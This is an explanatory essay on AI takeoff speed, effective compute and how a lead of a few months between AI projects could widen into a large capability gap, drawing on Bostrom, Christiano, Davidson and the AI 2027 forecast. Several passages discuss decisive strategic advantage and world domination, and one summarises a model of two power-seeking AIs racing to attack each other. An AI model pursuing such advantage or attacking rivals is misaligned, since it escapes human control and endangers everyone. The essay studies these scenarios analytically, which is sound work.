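# AI takeoff speed and the size of capability gaps between AI projects

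## AI projects, computing power and what takeoff speed means

In writing about artificial intelligence (AI), takeoff is the transition from AI that matches human experts to AI that far surpasses them, and takeoff speed is how quickly that transition happens. Writers have considered durations from minutes to centuries, partly because they disagree about how AI will develop and partly because they choose different start and end points for takeoff.

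The mathematician I. J. Good reasoned in 1965 that a machine better than any person at every intellectual activity could design even better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion" (quoted in Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, 2025). In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether a single project could outgrow the rest of the world in this way. The philosopher Nick Bostrom devoted a chapter of his 2014 book *Superintelligence* to the speed of this process, and forecasters have since tried to estimate that speed.

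Takeoff speed is of interest largely because it affects competition between AI projects. If one project is a few months ahead of the others, a faster takeoff means more progress in those months, and so a larger capability gap between the leader and the rest. Some people conclude that a small lead could become decisive. That depends on how much AI speeds up AI research, whether leads last while it does, and how large a gap has to be to matter, and people seriously disagree about each.

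### What an AI project works with

An AI project is an organisation, or a unit inside one, that trains its own general-purpose models and tries to make each better than the last. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind run the best-known ones, and a government programme would count too. A project has researchers, data, code, know-how and many chips, which are expensive. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a running list from a research group that tracks AI trends, Anthropic's bill for computing power and related infrastructure was almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

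AI researchers call computing power "compute". A project uses some of its compute for the main training run, which produces its next model, and some for experiments that test research ideas. It uses the rest to run finished models for customers or its own staff.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. More compute allows a larger model and more training data, which improves performance across many tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training compute for the most compute-intensive models grows about fivefold a year, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gave the same figure in November.

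The other source of capability is software progress: better algorithms, better data and better training methods, which let a model reach the same level with less computation. Suppose a new training method halves the compute that a given model needs. The project can train that model for half the price, or it can keep its budget and get the model that would otherwise have cost twice as much. Since the two routes lead to the same place, researchers multiply them together. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the usual definition:

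effective compute = training compute × compute efficiency gain

Forecasters count effective compute in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. If a project trained its last model on 1,000 chips and trains the next on 10,000 for the same length of time, its training compute goes up by one order of magnitude. If its researchers have also made training ten times more efficient in the meantime, effective compute goes up a hundredfold, or two orders of magnitude. Forecasters can add orders of magnitude instead of multiplying factors, which makes long forecasts easier to follow.

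Training compute grows fivefold a year, or 0.7 orders of magnitude. For software, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates, all between roughly threefold and fourfold a year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a wider range of twofold to sixfold. At threefold, software adds about 0.5 orders of magnitude, so effective compute, which combines the two, grows by 1.2 orders of magnitude a year, or about fifteenfold. Forethought, a research organisation, estimates that effective compute doubles about every three months, or sixteenfold a year. It also equates a capability jump like the one from OpenAI's GPT-3 to GPT-4 with about three orders of magnitude of effective compute. At 1.2 orders of magnitude a year, such a jump takes about two and a half years. OpenAI released those two models in 2020 and 2023, so Forethought's figure for the jump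 is at least plausible.

However, effective compute measures what goes into a model, and its link to what the model can do is an assumption. Its two factors, physical compute and algorithmic efficiency, may also not be independent. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) breaks past efficiency gains down into individual innovations and finds that many of the gains depend strongly on scale. The compute used to train notable models grew about fourfold a year over the same period, and that growth may explain most of the measured progress in algorithms, more than steady new ideas do. If so, a project that stopped adding chips would probably make slower software progress too, and a follower with fewer chips would gain less from the same ideas.

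### The research cycle

Software progress comes from experiments. A researcher picks an idea, writes the code to test it, runs it on the project's chips and interprets the result, which usually suggests what to try next. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), part of the research behind the AI 2027 scenario, describes a typical month in which most of the chips are used for the main training run. Teams share the rest, each doing perhaps one small training run a week, with even smaller runs in between to find bugs. Ideas that do well in these small runs are tested at larger scale, and the best are used in the main run.

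Coding is the easiest part of AI research to automate, because there is a lot of code to learn from and a computer can check whether a program passes its tests. Nobody has a comparable way to check whether an experiment was worth running. As of December 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading labs and does a growing share of the rest of the research. The labs also have stronger models than the ones they release, so public models are an imperfect guide to how much AI helps the labs' own researchers.

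Faster coding speeds up the whole research cycle by a smaller factor, because the steps that AI cannot shorten limit the pace. A hypothetical experiment might take ten days: four to write the code, four to run it, and two to interpret the results and decide what to do next. If AI writes the code 100 times faster, the cycle still takes about six days, so research goes only about 1.7 times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same hundredfold figure for coding, but allow for projects changing their priorities once code takes little time to write. They guess that software progress overall would speed up fivefold.

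In most industries, better tools help the people who make them, but usually very little. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group post on Bostrom's chapter, gives Google as an example. If Google's staff spend 0.5% of their hours searching the web and the company makes searching 10% faster, they save 0.05% of their time and produce the next improvement 1.0005 times as fast. AI research differs because the product could come to do most of the work of making its successor. Bostrom uses the term "crossover" for the point at which a system's own efforts drive most of its further improvement.

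AI could also speed up its own progress by helping to design better chips, and robots might one day build the chip factories, but these feedback loops are slower than the software one. Forethought estimates that training a new leading model takes about three months, getting a better chip design to customers in quantity takes many months, and building a new chip factory takes years. A software improvement can also spread through a project without anyone moving a physical object. Most forecasts of a very fast takeoff therefore concern a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own software and progress accelerates without more chips.

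### When the clock starts and stops

"Fast" and "slow" mean little unless the start and end points of takeoff are specified. The four most important definitions come from Bostrom, from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, from Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy (summarized at length on the blog Astral Codex Ten), and from AI 2027.

| Definition | Start | End | Durations |
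|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | AI on a par with an ordinary adult who has the usual tools and information | AI vastly beyond humanity's combined intellect | Fast: minutes to days. Moderate: months or years. Slow: decades or centuries |
| Christiano | A four-year period in which world output doubles | The first one-year period in which it doubles | Slow if the four-year doubling is complete before the one-year doubling begins; otherwise fast |
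| Davidson | AI that could do 20% of cognitive work, by economic value | AI that could do all of it | About three years |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | Superhuman coder: does the best engineer's coding work, 30 times faster and in 30 times as many copies as there are researchers | Superintelligence: much better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task | About one year, with very wide margins |

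Davidson's three-year takeoff forecast and AI 2027's one-year forecast may hardly conflict. Davidson's three years end with AI that can do everything people do, and he expects significantly superhuman AI within a further year. That last step would take about as long as the whole takeoff in AI 2027. Both forecasts are moderate on Bostrom's scale.

Changing the starting point has a similar effect. Labs will probably automate their own research before AI can do a fifth of the work in the wider economy. If so, someone who measures takeoff from when AI can do a fifth of AI research will report a longer takeoff than someone who measures it from when AI can do a fifth of the work in the economy, even if both expect the same events.

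Davidson's definition is useful because it connects takeoff speed to effective compute. A takeoff's length is the increase in effective compute it requires divided by the rate at which effective compute grows. Davidson's estimates of the increase needed to go from 20% to 100% range from one to nine orders of magnitude, with the most weight around four. At 1.2 orders of magnitude a year, one would take ten months, four would take a little over three years, and nine would take seven and a half years. Help from AI would shorten all of these times. Most of the uncertainty is in the size of the required increase, which nobody has measured.

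Christiano's test uses only economic statistics, so it requires no judgement about what counts as human-level. Hanson notes on the blog Overcoming Bias that the world economy takes about fifteen years to double, which means growth of about 5% a year. Doubling in four years means growth of 19% a year, and doubling in one year means 100%. In Christiano's slow takeoff, the world economy therefore grows at about four times its usual rate before it first doubles within a single year. If output never doubles within a year, there is no takeoff by this test.

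The argument for a slow takeoff is that very powerful AI will come before incredibly powerful AI and will already transform the world. In a 2021 debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky agreed that weaker AI would come first but denied that it would do much. He compared it to the almost critical nuclear pile that existed an hour before the first critical one and produced no useful power. He also argued that regulation and habit would slow the use of weaker AI, so world output could stay on trend until very late. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* makes a milder version of this argument. It suggests that AI might improve gradually for years but hardly affect the economy until just before it becomes transformative, so that takeoff would look fast in GDP figures even though capabilities had grown slowly.

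This seems a real drawback of the test for comparing projects. The test mixes how fast AI improves with how fast businesses and governments adopt it, and a gap between two labs can open while very little of either lab's best work is in use outside the labs.

Bostrom's and AI 2027's definitions avoid that problem but have another, since AI does not surpass humans at everything at the same time. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a survey of the terms in use, reports a proposal by Tobias Baumann to replace thresholds such as "human-level" with the share of economic activity that autonomous AI systems account for. That measure again depends on the economy. There may be no definition that avoids both problems, so the practical advice is to state the endpoints and give the time between them in months.

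### Timelines and jumps

Timelines are forecasts of when takeoff starts, and they can change while takeoff speed stays the same. Kokotajlo and Lifland separate the two by assuming a superhuman coder in March 2027 and then estimating how long the rest of takeoff would take. In December 2025 the successor to that work, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), put full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier model had. By itself, that revision concerns the starting date. The new model also changed the milestone that marks the start, from the superhuman coder to the automated coder, an AI that can replace a project's whole human coding staff.

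Takeoff could be short even if it takes decades to begin. In the discussion under *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, one commenter supposes that superintelligence needs 10³⁴ operations of training compute and that the first transformative AI needs a third of that. Projects might take decades to reach the lower figure, but would then need only about another year to reach the higher one.

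Discontinuity is a separate concept. Katja Grace, who studies the history of technology for sudden advances, defines a discontinuity as an advance that pushes some measure of progress well above its past trend. She measures its size by the years of ordinary progress it equals, so a ten-year discontinuity delivers a decade's improvement at once. A takeoff with no discontinuity can still be very fast. Astral Codex Ten compares this to Mount Everest, whose slope is steep but has no jumps.

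People have often used "slow" to mean "smooth". One post criticizes this usage and argues that a smooth takeoff may well be faster, because AI that is already useful helps develop its successors, whereas in a sudden takeoff AI contributes little until near the end. Christiano had similarly said that slow takeoff means a larger impact sooner. Yudkowsky objected that this comparison assumes superintelligence arrives on the same date in both scenarios, when the date depends on which scenario is true. His objection looks right to the extent that "sooner" means an earlier calendar date, but it does not affect the narrower point that smooth progress can be fast.

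A fast takeoff for the world is also different from a fast takeoff for one project. Hanson thinks AI could make the economy double in a matter of months, which is very fast by most standards. But he rejects what Overcoming Bias calls a "local explosion", in which one project with a tiny share of the world's resources overtakes everybody else within weeks. He reasons that better software leads to faster innovation, but that feedback helps a project pull ahead only if it is much stronger inside the project than outside. If each project's AI speeds up its research by about the same factor, the whole field takes off together.

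## How a lead in months becomes a gap in capability

Projects that take off together may not stay close together. Two projects can pass every milestone exactly three months apart while the distance between their AIs grows, because AI improves more in three fast months than in three slow ones. The argument that a small lead could become decisive builds on this:

1. Once AI does most of the work of AI research, progress becomes much faster.
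2. The leader's lead, measured in months, does not shrink in the same proportion.
3. The capability gap between the leader and its followers therefore widens.
4. A wide enough gap gives the leader a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a level of superiority sufficient for complete world domination.

If progress speeds up and the lead in months stays the same, it follows arithmetically that the capability gap widens. The other claims are empirical, and people can accept some and reject others.

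Versions of this argument are common. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote that year that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" because AI can eventually help to make smarter AI. *The Free World Must Prevail*, from the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness*, forecasts a military advantage from superintelligence that perhaps only nuclear weapons could match. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander supposes that the United States is on course to reach superintelligence three months before China, and suggests that China might then consider attacking American data centres. Three months is a trivial lead in most industries, so its importance here depends on how much AI improves in that time.

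### Bostrom's comparison with past races

The argument goes back to chapter 5 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which compares the length of takeoff with the typical time between rival projects. If takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly complete it before another one begins. If it lasts many years or decades, several projects will probably go through it at once, and none will get far enough ahead to dominate. For lengths in between, Bostrom thinks either outcome is possible.

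To estimate the usual interval, Bostrom looks at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union raced to develop.

| Technology | First | Second | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months |
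| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 month |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 months |
| Missile with several separately targeted warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 months |

(The 36 months for the fusion bomb do not fit the dates beside them. They do fit the Soviet test of November 1955, which used a more advanced design than the 1953 device.)

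Bostrom concludes that gaps of a few months to a few years are typical. Six races between the same two countries are a small sample, and all six needed large physical installations, which AI software does not need in the same way. Bostrom thinks mathematical discoveries may be a closer comparison. Academics discovered two of the main ideas of public-key cryptography in 1976 and 1978, but British government cryptographers had known them since the early 1970s and kept them secret.

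A more serious limitation is that each figure gives the interval at a single milestone, reached at the normal pace of human research. The table does not show whether a four-month gap would still be four months if research went ten times as fast. But Bostrom gives a reason to expect some minimum gap. One project will have better staff or better luck, and a rival that chose a worse approach might need many months to switch, even if it could watch the leader closely.

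Two projects can also be in takeoff at the same time and still end up far apart in capability. Bostrom compares them to two cyclists climbing a hill, one a little behind the other. The distance between them grows when the leader passes the top and speeds up. In his example, takeoff lasts a year and the leader starts six months ahead. Each project takes nine months to reach crossover, the point at which its AI does most of the work of improving itself, and three more to reach superintelligence. The leader therefore reaches superintelligence in month 12, three months before the follower reaches crossover.

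Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a reading-group discussion of the chapter, points out that most of a project's improvement before crossover comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving at a similar speed. If so, the gap should widen mostly after crossover.

### Gradual progress with rivals close behind

Christiano took part in Grace's discussion and agreed that very fast changes in capability could give one project a decisive strategic advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world. Without such changes, he saw little reason to treat AI as different from other technologies. He noted that even if a project with a billion-dollar budget became 10,000 times more productive, it would produce only a modest fraction of world output.

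If weaker AI transforms the world first, the leading project will face rivals, companies and armies that have good AI of their own. Kokotajlo (2019) summarizes this view in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* before disputing it. On this view, sudden jumps in technology are very rare, and one project is very unlikely to produce more innovations than everyone else combined. AI would spread through trade and theft, as industrial technology did, and coalitions of slightly weaker projects would keep the leader in check.

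Even without sudden jumps, two projects on a smooth but steep curve can be far apart in capability. Gradual progress keeps rivals close only if growth is moderate, leads are very short, or leads shrink as growth accelerates. The trade and theft in Kokotajlo's summary would shorten leads, and that seems to be the stronger part of the case for small gaps.

### The arithmetic of a fixed lead

Suppose that both projects follow the same path, with the follower L months behind. If x(t) is the leader's effective compute at time t, the follower's is x(t − L). The gap between them is whatever the leader has gained in the last L months:

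log x(t) − log x(t − L) = the sum of the growth rate over the last L months

With the growth rate in orders of magnitude a year and the lead in years, a steady rate makes this a single multiplication:

gap in orders of magnitude = growth rate × lead

At tenfold growth a year, or one order of magnitude, a three-month lead is worth a quarter of an order of magnitude, which is a factor of about 1.8 (10^0.25). Tenfold is a round figure used for simplicity, a little below current estimates of about fifteenfold. The table below shows what the same lead is worth if projects make several years of ordinary progress in one. Its last column uses Forethought's estimate that the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 took about three orders of magnitude.

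| Pace of progress | Gain in three months, in orders of magnitude | Leader's effective compute ÷ follower's | Share of a GPT-3 to GPT-4 jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.25 | 1.8 | One twelfth |
| Three years in one | 0.75 | 5.6 | One quarter |
| Ten years in one | 2.5 | 316 | Five sixths |

These are illustrations, not forecasts, and estimates of how likely such compression is depend on how growth in AI research is modeled. But they show that for the same lead in months, progress ten times as fast makes the gap ten times as large in orders of magnitude, which raises the ratio between the projects' capabilities to its tenth power.

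If progress becomes ten times as fast, the lead has to fall from three months to about nine days to keep the leader's effective compute at 1.8 times the follower's. If the lead falls only to one month, the leader still has 6.8 times as much. Shrinking leads would therefore refute the argument only if they shrank by about the same factor as progress sped up. AI-assisted theft might shrink them that much, but whether leads hold is an empirical question.

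The full gap also takes time to appear. One month after progress becomes ten times as fast, the last three months consist of two slow months and one fast one, so the leader is ahead by a factor of ten. The gap reaches a factor of 316 only after three fast months.

### Accelerating progress and a ceiling

Under exponential growth, the growth rate is constant, so the ratio between the capabilities of two projects a fixed time apart is constant too. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) illustrates this with national economies. If the US economy is eight times the size of the British one and both grow at the same rate, it will stay eight times as large. Output has doubled about every thirty years, so an eightfold difference, which is three doublings, is equivalent to a head start of about ninety years.

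The ratio changes if growth feeds on itself. In a simple model of this, the growth rate is proportional to the level already reached, so that AI that is twice as capable improves at twice the rate:

dx/dt = cx²

Here c is a constant. The solution is x = 1/(c × time left), where "time left" runs down to a date at which x becomes infinite, which mathematicians call the blow-up. A follower on the same path has L more months left than the leader. Dividing one solution by the other gives

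leader's level ÷ follower's level = 1 + L/(time left)

If the lead stays at three months, the ratio is 1.25 when the leader has twelve months left, 2 when it has three months left, 4 when it has one month left, and about 14 when it has a week left.

Forethought applies this equation to countries that start at different sizes. A difference in size is equivalent to a lead in time, because the smaller country is at an earlier point on the same curve. In the simplest version, without trade or copying, the largest economy ends up producing more than 99% of world output. Bostrom's illustration of an intelligence explosion follows a similar curve. Capability takes 18 months to double before crossover, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and capability goes to infinity 18 months after crossover.

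Capability can't become infinite, so any such equation must stop applying before the blow-up date. A project might run short of chips or data, or its software might approach the best that its hardware allows. If the leader stops improving at such a limit, the follower reaches the same level L months later and the gap closes.

Suppose AI improves by one order of magnitude a year before takeoff, then by five orders of magnitude in six months, and then stops. The follower is three months behind. The table shows both projects' capabilities relative to the level at which takeoff begins.

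| Months since the leader's takeoff began | Leader, in orders of magnitude | Follower, in orders of magnitude | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 0.83 | −0.17 | 10 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 0 | 316 |
| 6 | 5 | 2.5 | 316 |
| 8 | 5 | 4.17 | 6.8 |
| 9 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

If capability grew by the same five orders of magnitude in one month instead of six, a leader with a three-month head start would be about 100,000 times ahead for two months, and the follower would catch up in month four. A faster takeoff makes the gap larger but also ends it sooner, unless the leader uses the time to stop its rivals.

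However fast the takeoff, the leader reaches any given level exactly L months before the follower. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The Polarity Problem*, turn this into a model of conflict between two power-seeking AIs. Takeoff in their model ends when an AI is running autonomously and can plan an attack or a defence. The leader wins if it can attack before the follower's defence is ready:

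takeoff time + attack time < lag + takeoff time + defence time

Takeoff time appears on both sides and cancels out, so takeoff speed has no effect on who wins in this simplest form of the model. The outcome depends on whether the leader can prepare an attack in less time than the lag and the follower's preparations combined.

I think this mostly clarifies what speed contributes in Bostrom's comparison, although it looks like a problem for it. In a fast takeoff, the leader faces a weaker opponent during its lead, but the lead doesn't last longer. Speed therefore matters to the extent that a larger capability gap makes attacks quicker or defences slower, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein allow that more advanced AI would change the speed of both.

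### Projects on different paths

So far both projects have followed the same path. Real projects differ in how many chips they have, and the effect of this difference depends on why the follower is behind.

If two projects have identical software but one has a third of the other's chips, the follower has to make up a factor of three. At fifteenfold growth a year, that takes almost five months. If software progress becomes ten times as fast in both projects, it takes about one month. The lead in months shrinks in proportion to the speed-up in overall growth, and the capability gap does not widen. A lead that consists only of extra chips is therefore an exception to the argument, provided that the follower's software keeps up.

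A project with fewer chips may not keep up, because chips also run the experiments and the AI researchers. Suppose two projects start level, but a shortage of chips limits the follower to 80% of the leader's speed. If the leader gains five orders of magnitude in six months, the follower gains four. The leader is now ten times ahead, and its lead in time has grown from zero to six weeks, which is how long the follower needs to reach the level the leader has already reached. How much a shortage of chips slows research is disputed, so the 80% is only an example.

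A project with less compute can still have good software at the start of takeoff. If its software is also three months behind the leader's, the two disadvantages multiply. When software improves threefold a year, a three-month lag is a gap of 1.3 times, and a threefold disadvantage in chips widens it to about 4 times. When software progress is ten times as fast, the same lag is a gap of about 16 times, and the chips widen it to about 47 times.

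Followers can also copy the leader, which lets them make the same progress faster than the leader did. Forethought finds this the most convincing objection to its argument that one country could outgrow the rest of the world. It tentatively concludes that the leading country could still do so, but only with a concerted effort to keep its technology from spreading. Bostrom writes that copying may get harder as the gap grows, because a follower too far behind might not understand the leader's advances or have the technology to use them.

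How much a small follower gains from copying also depends on what it copies. Epoch AI suggests that better data may account for most software progress. A small follower could probably use better data without matching the leader's chips, but it would gain less from innovations that work best at large scale.

Followers might also pool their resources. Forethought supposes that the United States has 25% of world output when accelerating growth begins. If the other countries trade with one another, they act as a single economy with the remaining 75% and outgrow the United States. A country or trading bloc has to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world. By the same logic, two AI projects that shared their research might overtake a leader larger than either of them, but commercial rivals would have to be willing to share.

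### Effective compute and what AI can do

An AI with 316 times the effective compute is not necessarily 316 times as good at anything. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a more direct measure of ability, the time horizon, which is how long people take to do the tasks that an AI completes half of the time. The evaluator METR developed this measure. Between 2018 and 2025, OpenAI's research and development compute and the time horizon of its AI agents both grew roughly exponentially. The paper's model implies that the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to that of compute.

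Two exponential trends in the same years are weak evidence that one causes the other. But if a similar relationship holds for effective compute, and a tenfold increase makes the time horizon about 3.2 times as long, then effective compute ratios of 1.8, 5.6 and 316 become time horizon ratios of about 1.3, 2.4 and 18. With a ratio of 18, when the leader's AI could do tasks that take a person a month, the follower's could do tasks that take a little over a day.

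Some abilities also have thresholds. In his debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky gave the example of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. The second version was good enough to start replacing other methods of finding those shapes, but the first was not. A small gap in effective compute can separate success from failure on such a task, while even a 316-fold gap may make no difference on a task that both projects' AIs already do almost perfectly.

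The gap can look smaller still when measured in economic output. If the world economy is doubling in a year, which is the end point of Christiano's definition of takeoff, a country three months behind on the same path has only 16% less output than the leader.

### Adoption delays between countries

*The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), calculates how a fixed delay affects national incomes. It treats an economy as a set of tasks, each done by a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper. As machines take over more tasks, growth speeds up.

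In the central scenario, rich economies automate along an S-shaped curve over 15 years, and full automation brings growth of about 18% a year. Poorer countries follow the same curve ten years later. After 25 years, average income in the developing world is about a fifth of what it would have been without the delay. The formula for a fixed lead gives almost the same answer, because ten years of growth at 18% multiplies income by 5.2.

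The gap then stays at about fivefold if growth remains high everywhere, and widens very rapidly if growth keeps accelerating. If the boost from AI fades, poorer countries catch up because it fades later for them, much as the follower catches up when the leader hits a ceiling. Poorer countries could also grow faster than rich ones, but only if they could copy ideas cheaply, and Coefficient Giving expects much of the gain to depend on expensive machines.

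The fivefold gap follows from the assumptions, so it is not separate evidence that delays persist. Coefficient Giving chose ten years partly because earlier technologies spread slowly. The internet reached poor countries about six years after rich ones, and smartphones took about fifteen years to reach half of sub-Saharan Africa.

In the model, the delay can also shrink. A country adopts late because machines are expensive there relative to wages, so it has to wait for their cost to fall. If its ratio of machine costs to wages is ten times that of an early adopter, and machine costs halve every three years, it waits about ten years. If costs halved every eighteen months, it would wait about five. Faster progress therefore shortens this kind of delay in proportion, just as it shortens a lead that consists only of extra chips.

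A follower could also fare worse than the model assumes. Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft, objected that many countries never completed earlier industrial transitions. British income per person was about five times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's today. Coefficient Giving agrees that assuming a pure delay is probably too optimistic. AI projects could diverge in the same way if a follower ran out of money or lost access to chips before it finished takeoff. The gap would then not close when the leader reached its ceiling.

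## The AI 2027 takeoff forecast

The value of a three-month lead depends on how much AI improves in three months of takeoff. In their April 2025 research for the scenario AI 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a median forecast of about one year from the superhuman coder to superintelligence.

For each step of takeoff, the AI 2027 takeoff forecast estimates how long human researchers would take without AI, and how much AI would speed up the work. If a step would take humans four years and AI makes research ten times as fast, it takes about five months. The forecast assumes the project gets no extra chips, so all the progress comes from software.

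The takeoff forecast also assumes that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, as it does in the scenario. That was earlier than the forecasters' medians in *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which were 2028 for Jurkovic, 2030 for Lifland, and 2033 for professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch. They all still considered 2027 one of the most likely years.

### Four milestones

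In AI 2027, the superhuman coder is as good as the best engineer and works 30 times faster. The project can use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many copies of it as there are researchers. People still choose most of the experiments.

The superhuman AI researcher meets the same standard in every part of AI research, including research taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them.

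The superintelligent AI researcher is vastly better than any human researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland define "vastly" as twice the gap between the median and the best researcher at the leading company. They measure the gap as a ratio, so doubling it means squaring the ratio. If the best researcher is three times as good as the median one, the superintelligent AI researcher is nine times as good as the best.

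Superintelligence meets a similar standard in every cognitive task, with the median professional in each field as the reference point.

| Milestone | Human-only time to the next milestone (80% interval) | AI R&D progress multiplier | Median date (80% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 15% chance of no time at all; otherwise 4 years (1.5 to 10) | 5 | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 19 years (2.3 to 380) | 25 | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) |
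| Superintelligent AI researcher | 95 years (2.4 to 1,000,000) | 250 | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) |
| Superintelligence | – | 2,000 | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) |

An 80% interval leaves a 10% chance on each side, so the forecast gives a 10% chance that superintelligence arrives after 2100, even if a superhuman coder exists in 2027.

A multiplier of 5 means one week of research with AI achieves as much as five weeks without it. The multiplier measures relative speed, so it can be very high while progress is slow. AI 2027 gives the example of a field in which human researchers halve the cost of training a GPT-4-class model every year. With a multiplier of 100, the cost would halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times. Research would then meet the same diminishing returns that humans alone would have met after five to ten years.

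The human-only years are meant to allow for this, since later discoveries are harder and take people longer. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview published in August 2026, Lifland says the team's original model of the years before the superhuman coder mistakenly assumed that doubling the speed of research with AI would double the rate of progress, however few easy discoveries were left. The takeoff forecast avoids that mistake because it compares AI with humans who start from the same point.

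### How long humans would take

For the step from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher, Kokotajlo and Lifland consider what the coder might lack:

- **Nothing (15%).** People often guess wrongly which skills will be hard for AI, so the first superhuman coder may already be a superhuman AI researcher.
- **Skills that new training exercises could teach with no more compute than the coder needed (25%).** Human engineers would need about two years to design, build and test the exercises.
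- **Skills that take much more compute to train (30%).** Researchers would first have to make training more efficient, which might take five years.
- **Something that needs a scientific advance (30%).** AI may need new methods to learn work that is harder to grade than code. This might also take five years.

The AI 2027 takeoff forecast combines the last three cases into a median of four years. It predicts years rather than decades because researchers overcame many similar barriers in the preceding decade. Game-playing AI, for example, went from AlphaGo, which mastered the board game Go, to EfficientZero, which learns games from far less data. The assumed date of 2027 also favours a short step because, according to the forecast, most obstacles that could block a superhuman AI researcher then would also block a superhuman coder.

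The 19 years for the next step come from a formula. It assumes that each doubling of all the research done so far improves AI's research ability by a fixed factor. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that the total will be about ten years of research, at the 2025 pace, when AI matches the company's median researcher. Humans would then need another five years to build the superhuman AI researcher, which takes the total from 10 to 15 and so multiplies it by 1.5. The step to the superintelligent AI researcher is twice as large by definition, so the total has to grow by a factor of 1.5 twice more:

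15 × 1.5 × 1.5 ≈ 34, and 34 − 15 = 19 years

The result is very sensitive to the estimate that humans would need five years to get from the median researcher to the superhuman one. If they needed only one year, the next step would take them 2.3 years. If they needed ten, it would take 60, and if they needed 25, it would take almost 400. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% interval for the first step runs from one to 25 years.

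For the last step, the AI 2027 takeoff forecast uses the same formula, with a guess that superintelligence is another 1.5 jumps of this size away and an interval from 0.3 to 7.5. The medians alone give 80 years, and a simulation that draws each input from its whole range gives 95. The forecast describes the upper end of a million years as probably too high, but considers it conceivable that software progress on a fixed stock of chips would slow dramatically before superintelligence.

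Lifland told AXRP that the human-only years are the method's biggest weakness, because it is hard to know how to ask about them. This weakness is worst in the last step, which accounts for 95 of the 118 years. Researchers can at least picture what a superhuman coder would lack, but nobody has experience improving an AI that is already much better than they are at AI research.

### Why a superhuman coder would make research five times as fast

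Kokotajlo and Lifland multiply several effects to get from coding that is about 100 times as fast to research that is five times as fast.

| Effect of fast, cheap coding | Factor |
|---|---|
| Concentrating chips on the most important project | 1.5 to 3 |
| Finding ways to run smaller experiments | 1.2 to 2 |
| Wasting less compute | 1.2 to 2 |
| Running more elaborate experiments | 1.1 to 1.5 |
| Blind spots that all copies of the same AI share | 0.8 to 1 |

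The largest effect is that faster coding makes it more useful to concentrate a company's chips on its best team. Suppose that team has 20% of the chips. Giving it all of them today would make it only about 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would be mostly idle while people wrote the next piece of code. If coding took almost no time, the team could start each experiment as soon as the last one ended, and having all the chips would make it about five times as fast.

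It is easier to picture how superhuman coders could reduce waste. Today even medium-sized experiments often run overnight with nobody watching. Superhuman coders could look for bugs beforehand, monitor each run and stop it once the result was clear.

The factors multiply to 5.8, with a 90% interval from 3.4 to 10. Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast 5, and say this "is just a guess". The list leaves out some benefits, such as better training exercises and some help with choosing experiments, but the same approach gives an implausibly high answer for the superhuman AI researcher.

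### Three estimates for the superhuman AI researcher

That implausible answer is 417, with a 90% interval from 130 to 1,900. It comes from adding more effects to the list, such as a factor of 2 to 8 for having many more AIs think about which experiments to run. Kokotajlo and Lifland set this estimate aside because it "feels too high".

For their next estimate, Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that every researcher at the company is replaced by a digital copy that works 30 times as fast. The copies share the same chips, so each has a thirtieth as much compute for every hour of its own working time. To judge how much that would slow the copies down, Kokotajlo and Lifland used two informal polls. Six AI safety researchers answered one on Slack, and their median answer was that with a tenth of their compute they would work at 60% of their current speed. Answers ranged from 20% to 100%. The other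 poll, on Twitter, had 185 responses, and the median respondent expected ten times as much compute to make research 1.2 to 2 times as fast.

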